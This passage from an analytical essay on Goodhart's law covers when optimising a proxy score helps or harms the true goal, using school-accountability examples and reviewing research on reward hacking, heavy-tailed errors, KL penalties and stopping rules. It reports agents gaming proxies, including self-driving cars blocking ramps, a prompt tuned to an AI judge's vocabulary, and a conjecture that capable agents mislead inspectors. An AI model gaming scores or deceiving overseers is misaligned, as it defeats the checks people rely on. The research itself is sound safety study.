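Suppose no weight is negative. If g·m_j is greater than d_jτ_j for some channel, the principal can give that channel alone a tiny weight. The gain is proportional to the weight and the costs to its square, so the surplus is positive. If no channel meets this condition, the first sum is never positive, and any score that affects the agent at all makes the surplus negative. A set that improves on not scoring therefore exists exactly when some channel satisfies

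g·m_j > d_jτ_j

The left-hand side is the value of the effort the channel attracts per unit of weight, and the right-hand side is the damage from the tampering it attracts. The condition stays the same if the principal cares only about the goal and ignores the agent's costs.

For the persistence report, g·m = 1 and τ = 2, so the limit is d = 0.5.

| Damage per unit of tampering | Best weight on the report | Surplus added |
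|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

When tampering was only wasteful, the best weight on the report became small but never reached zero. When tampering damages the goal, the authority should drop the report once the damage is large enough, even if the report costs nothing to collect. If the report is twice as easy to tamper with (τ = 4), that threshold falls to d = 0.25.

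This conclusion depends on the damage starting with the first unit of tampering. If the damage instead grew with the square of tampering, so that a little tampering did almost no damage, a small enough weight would always help whenever g·m_j is positive. An authority would therefore have to find out how much a small amount of gaming harms pupils. Random error in the readings doesn't change the condition, because the loss from risk also grows with the square of the weight.

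The quantity g·m_j − d_jτ_j corresponds to the right-hand column of the insurance table. Shavit and colleagues allow negative weights, so their insurer can also use the motorcycle licence by charging licence holders more. A negative weight on the persistence report would help little, because staff could easily report low persistence. But a deduction for recorded tampering is also a negative weight, and it can make the report worth scoring even above the limit.

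### A working system as the benchmark

If the principal already has a system that works tolerably well, optimising a score needs to improve on that system, not just on having no score. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare an optimised proxy with a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it can do worse on the true reward than the base policy.

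One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But the cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Commute times, as measured by the true reward, were about 25 times as bad as under the base policy. Optimising the proxy also did worse than the base policy in the four other environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested, including one that trained a language model.

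They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new behaviour departs from the base policy. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not improve. The bound also doesn't cover behaviour that never occurs under the base policy.

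This benchmark makes safety achievable in cases where the ranking standard rules it out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense.

In the linear model, a better benchmark makes it harder for a new channel to qualify. Suppose the present score already induces effort a. Adding channel k at a small weight improves the surplus only if

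m_k·(g − a) > d_kτ_k

For example, suppose the authority already gives the syllabus test its best weight of 1 and is considering adding a teachers' report on the syllabus with m = (1, 0), τ = 2 and d = 0.25. The report is better than no score, because 1 is greater than 0.5. But the test already induces all the syllabus work the authority wants, so the left-hand side of the new condition is 0 and adding the report would make things worse.

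### Why channels can't be certified one at a time

Testing each channel separately doesn't tell an authority which channels are safe to combine. In the classroom example, each mark on its own leads to cheating, so separate tests could reject marks that are safe together. Another example in Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper has channels that are safe separately but not together. In school terms, an hour of teaching a subject raises that subject's test score by 3, and an hour of drilling general test technique raises the scores in both subjects by 2.

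| Weights on the two measures | Student who can study or cheat | School that can teach or drill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Cheats | Teaches one subject |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Cheats | Teaches one subject |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Studies | Drills |

Each of the school's tests is safe alone, but weighting them equally makes drilling the school's best strategy. Kleinberg and Raghavan state that only one of the two measures can carry weight, but the middle row shows that unequal weights can be safe too. No weights will lead the school to teach both subjects, because 45 minutes of drilling raises scores on the tests as much as an hour of teaching split evenly between the subjects. To get both subjects taught, the authority needs a test on which drilling doesn't raise scores.

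If two committees each propose a safe set of weights for the same measures, averaging the two sets can still introduce gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct a case with three measures and diminishing returns, in which the weights (1, 0.70, 0.68) and (1, 0.36, 0.25) each lead the agent to divide all its effort between two desirable activities. Their average, (1, 0.53, 0.46), leads it to put some effort into an undesirable one.

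Removing a measure can do the same, as Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*. In their model, a person qualifies by meeting any one of several criteria and chooses the one that takes the least effort. Suppose a student can earn a diploma through a project, which teaches useful skills, or through an exam, which the student would pass by cramming. If the project takes less effort, the student does it and learns something, but if the school then abolishes the project, the student crams for the exam instead.

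The school can still find the best set of criteria that leads to no gaming with a simple procedure. It starts with all the criteria, removes any that someone would meet by gaming, and repeats this with the remaining criteria until nobody games. If a criterion is someone's easiest option in a large set, it is also the easiest in any smaller set that contains it, so no safe set can include a removed criterion. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this procedure qualifies as many people as possible without passing anyone unqualified. The school must know, or be able to observe, how people would meet each criterion. If it tolerates up to a given number of unqualified graduates, finding the best set becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

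### Which arrangements leave an admissible set

The verdicts in the table assume non-negative weights and no record of tampering. The clean span is the set of directions in which the principal can steer effort by weighting only clean channels. Costs are quadratic except in the row with a fixed time budget.

| Arrangement | Ranking standard | Effort standard | No-score standard |
|---|---|---|---|
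| Goal inside the clean span | Met | Met | Met |
| Goal partly outside the clean span, but some clean channel has g·m_j > 0 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Every channel freely tamperable, but tampering only wastes effort | Not met | Not met | Met with small weights, though the gain approaches zero as tampering gets easier |
| Every channel tamperable, with a fixed time budget and no quicker substitute for honest work | Not met | Met with the right weights | Met |
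| Damage from tampering at or above the limit on every channel | Not met | Not met | Not met |

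## How the strength of optimisation changes the answer

A score that meets the no-score standard when someone searches only a little for high readings can fail it when they search harder. An authority that uses a test to pick the top-scoring half of its 10,000 schools as models for the rest puts little pressure on the test. Picking only the top-scoring school puts a great deal of pressure on the same test.

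### Selecting on an imperfect score

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Let ε² be the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. If G and ξ are independent, the correlation between score and goal is

1/√(1 + ε²)

For example, it is 0.71 when ε = 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then keep only the highest-scoring candidates and ask what happens to G as they keep fewer.

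The answer depends on the upper tail of the discrepancy ξ, which determines how quickly very large values become rare. If ξ is normal, they become rare extremely fast. If ξ is exponential, the probability of exceeding a value x is divided by the same factor each time x increases by one unit. If ξ has a power-law tail, that probability falls only in proportion to x^(−α) for large x, where a lower exponent α means a thicker tail.

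Suppose school quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three tests each have ε = 1 but differ in their tails. The power-law test has an exponent of 3. The table gives the average quality of the selected schools. (The figures follow from the model and are not in the paper.)

| Schools selected | Normal discrepancy | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
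| Top 20% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Top 10% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Top 1% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

All three tests have the same correlation with quality. As selection becomes extreme, the quality of those selected keeps rising with one test, levels off with another, and falls back nearly to its level without selection with the third. An authority that compared the tests by selecting the top 20% would choose the power-law test, which is the worst of the three for picking a single winner.

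To pass a high threshold, a poor school needs a larger error than a good one. With a normal discrepancy, the good school's advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises. With the exponential discrepancy, a perfect school is 32 times as likely to pass as the worst one at any threshold above 1. With the power law, the perfect school is 8 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2 but only 1.4 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, where the schools that pass are those with the largest errors.

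A falling correlation between the measure and quality among the selected candidates does not by itself indicate harm. If quality and discrepancy are both normal and ε = 1, moving from the top 1% to the top 0.01% lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.22 but raises average quality from 1.9 to 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. This is regressional Goodhart, which reduces the gain from selection but does not reverse it.

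El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb for thick tails, selecting no smaller a share than ε. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share allowed would be roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a rough guide for small discrepancies and a goal with a limited range. It would rule out any selection in the table, where ε = 1, yet choosing the top 20% with the power-law test raises quality from 0.50 to 0.81.

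If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on the two exponents. Extreme selection keeps working when the discrepancy has the thinner tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation turns negative whenever the discrepancy has the thicker tail, but their formula gives a negative correlation only if the exponents differ by more than 1. With a smaller difference, a few of the selected candidates are good enough to keep raising the average.

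### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, because large errors may be more likely for bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker at lower levels. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

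They also simulate a recommendation system that asks users whether they want more or less of something. The score correctly estimates users' original tastes but underestimates how much those tastes drift towards what users have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the score has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. True satisfaction is 56,539 for the best version but 986 for the version with the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

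Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define the outcomes by what happens to the goal:

- Benign: the correlation fades, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The normal test in the table is benign and the exponential one is weak. The power-law test is also weak by these definitions, because quality returns to its average rather than to zero. The 2024 paper calls the power-law test strong because it uses "strong" for any negative correlation among the top candidates.

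If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, dependence changes little. Let a and b be their variances and c their covariance. Among candidates with scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This rises with m whenever a + c is positive, which means that the score and the goal are positively correlated to begin with. Under joint normality, the authority therefore only needs to check that this correlation is positive.

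Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case combines an exponential goal with a power-law discrepancy that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Extreme selection then drives the expected goal to zero. They find that as the score threshold rises, the expected goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but fewer candidates pass a given threshold when the tail is thin. Comparing equal shares of candidates instead removes the difference in the limit, where the expected goal roughly equals the share selected.

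### What averaging several proxies does

Averaging k proxies with independent discrepancies of equal variance divides ε² by k. With ε = 1, averaging four proxies raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89. How much this helps under extreme selection again depends on the tail.

With exponential discrepancies, averaging four proxies raises the level at which quality stops improving from 0.74 to 0.93. With power-law discrepancies, it only delays the decline. The average of k discrepancies usually exceeds a very large value x because a single one of them exceeds kx. There are k ways for this to happen, each with a probability proportional to (kx)^(−α), so averaging multiplies the tail by

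k^(1−α)

and leaves the exponent unchanged. With four proxies and α = 3, large errors become 16 times rarer. The authority can therefore be about 16 times as selective before it suffers the same loss. Choosing the top 0.01% by the average gives a quality of about 0.59 instead of 0.53, but even stricter selection still brings quality back to 0.50. The thicker the tail, the less averaging helps. With α = 2.1, four proxies make large errors only 4.6 times rarer.

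Majka and El-Mhamdi list the aggregation of metrics as an open question and suggest that a combined metric might be more robust because its variance is lower. For power-law discrepancies, lower variance is not enough. Taking the median would do more, because it changes the exponent. The median of three proxies has a large discrepancy only if at least two of them do, which doubles the exponent if large discrepancies are independent. Suppose the goal has a power-law tail with exponent 5 and each discrepancy has exponent 3. Extreme selection on the average of the three proxies then returns the expected value of the goal to what it was without selection. Selection on their median keeps raising it, because the median's discrepancy has exponent 6 and so a thinner tail than the goal. If one event produces a huge discrepancy in all three proxies, the median's discrepancy has the same exponent as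 each of theirs.

### Stopping before the goal falls

A principal can also limit how far the agent pursues the score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The paper describes each policy by its visit counts and measures a proxy's quality by its angle to the true reward, which corresponds to the angle between s and g in the linear model.

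The possible visit counts fill a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside it first moves in the direction that raises the score fastest. This also raises the goal if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the goal fastest. When the agent reaches a face, it can raise the score further only by moving along that face, which may lower the goal.

For example, suppose a school has an hour to divide between the syllabus and persistence. The score rises along s = (0.8, 0.6) and the goal along g = (0.6, 0.8), which is 16 degrees away. Starting from nothing, the school increases both activities until the hour is full, with about 34 minutes for the syllabus and 26 for persistence. The score is then 0.71 and the goal 0.69. The school can still raise the score to 0.80 by giving the whole hour to the syllabus, but this cuts the goal to 0.60.

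Suppose the authority doesn't know g but knows that it lies within an angle θ of s. A small step is sure not to lower the goal if its direction is within 90° − θ of s. The authority should therefore stop the school when the increase in the score per unit of distance moved falls below

|s| sin θ

In the example, that increase drops from 1 to 0.14 when the hour is full. This is below the limit of 0.28, so the authority stops the school there and avoids the loss.

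But the rule stops the school at the same point for every goal within the angle, including goals that further optimisation would serve. If the true goal were (0.94, 0.35), also 16 degrees from s, giving the whole hour to the syllabus would raise the value of that goal from 0.69 to 0.94. The school would miss this gain by following the rule.

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids at most 14 squares wide. Without the rule, stronger optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it cut the reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The agent stops too early if the principal overestimates θ, and the result can be as bad as with no rule if the principal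 underestimates it.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much a proxy must reveal about the goal to be safe when an extremely capable agent optimises it. They prove that, under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

V is the lowest expected value that the designer considers safe. The number q is slightly above the value that results from fully optimising a proxy unrelated to the goal. The number p is the average probability, over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about the outcome for which this average is highest.

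If V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement would be prohibitive, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is much less than a full description of one unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

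The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is doubtful for broad groups. For example, a capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep a power grid running, so p for that group would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorem therefore shows that a safe proxy could need an enormous amount of information, but not that a safe proxy for a realistic goal would.

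Their positive result needs very little information. Suppose the agent maximises

λ × (proxy value) − (KL divergence from its starting behaviour)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different behaviours have changed, and it is zero if they haven't changed at all. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy and some λ do better than the best policy chosen without information. (This requires that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand really are better than others.) They call this Goldilocks' Law.

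At low pressure, the goal improves by roughly λ times its covariance with the proxy under the starting behaviour, so a small amount of optimisation helps if the two are positively correlated. The theorem doesn't establish how large λ can safely be for a given proxy.

### Staying close to the starting behaviour

Developers often use a KL penalty when they train language models on a reward learned from human ratings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's effect also depends on the tail of the reward's error. If the tail is light, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If it is heavy, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. Such a policy can make rare outputs with enormous errors slightly more likely, which adds little divergence from the starting model.

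If the errors are bounded, distance does give a guarantee. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to optimise a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. Suppose the score's error always lies in a range of width B. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is d, the average error can change by at most

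B√(d/2)

The bound applies to all three methods, provided the principal controls the change in behaviour itself and not just the number of words in a prompt edit. Wahi describes one prompt change that raised a production system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system did not identify defects any more precisely.

Wahi reports no new experiments with language models, but illustrates the methods with an exact calculation for five possible outputs. They occur with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Proxy A gives its highest score to the rarest output, while proxy B gives its highest score to the most common one, which is worthless. The table shows the average true quality when the system draws several candidates and returns the one with the highest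 score. (Most of these figures follow from Wahi's probabilities but aren't in the paper.)

| Candidates drawn | Quality with proxy A | Quality with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with true quality under the starting behaviour, yet using it to select from 1,000 candidates gives lower quality than not selecting at all. Proxy B has a correlation of −0.43, so optimising for it does harm from the first step, and limiting the optimisation cannot make it useful.

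A more restricted method isn't always safer. Wahi tries a limited way of shifting the probabilities, as a stand-in for prompt changes. It ends at a quality of 0.60 with proxy A, because it can't concentrate on the rarest output, but at 0.04 with proxy B, because the flawed output is already common.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. For a system that picks the best of n candidates, d is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With eight candidates, the bound allows proxy A's average error to rise by 0.78, but the actual rise is 0.10. With 20 or more, it allows a rise of more than 1, which is already impossible given the range of the errors. Distance alone also doesn't show which of two policies is more exploitative. In another of Wahi's examples, the policy that moves less has the larger error, because it moves towards the flawed output.

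### Setting a limit without knowing the goal

These limits all seem to require knowledge that the principal lacks. Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore propose limiting optimisation to leave a safety margin, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. But it is hard to choose the size of the margin for the same reason, since it is large enough only if optimisation stops before the unknown breaking point.

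A principal who knows almost nothing about the goal can still cap the possible harm by limiting how far behaviour moves. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by at most √(d/2) when behaviour moves a distance d, whatever the proxy is. To guarantee a fall of no more than 0.05, the principal must keep d at or below 0.005. This is very restrictive, since picking the better of two candidates can already produce a d of 0.19. The cap is also the same for a useful proxy and a useless one, so it isn't evidence that the score does any good.

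To allow more optimisation safely, an authority needs some knowledge of the goal, but not a formula for it. Karwowski and colleagues point out that a principal with an expensive way to judge true reward, such as expert assessment, can use it to estimate θ. An authority could likewise tighten its selection in stages and have inspectors examine some of the selected schools at each stage. With the power-law test, the inspectors would find average quality falling from 0.81 to 0.77 and then 0.65, and the authority could go back to selecting the top 20% without needing to know the tail in advance.

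The principal can sometimes also infer the tail of the errors from the tail of the scores, because if the goal has a limited range, extremely high scores must come from error. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy tails. A sample also provides little information about events much rarer than those it contains, so a thousand readings can't establish what would happen if the authority chose the best of a million.

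Maier and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest where the principal can't inspect results in time or can't undo the harm. Inspection also fails if stronger agents learn to mislead the inspectors, as Wang and Huang conjecture they would beyond a capability threshold.
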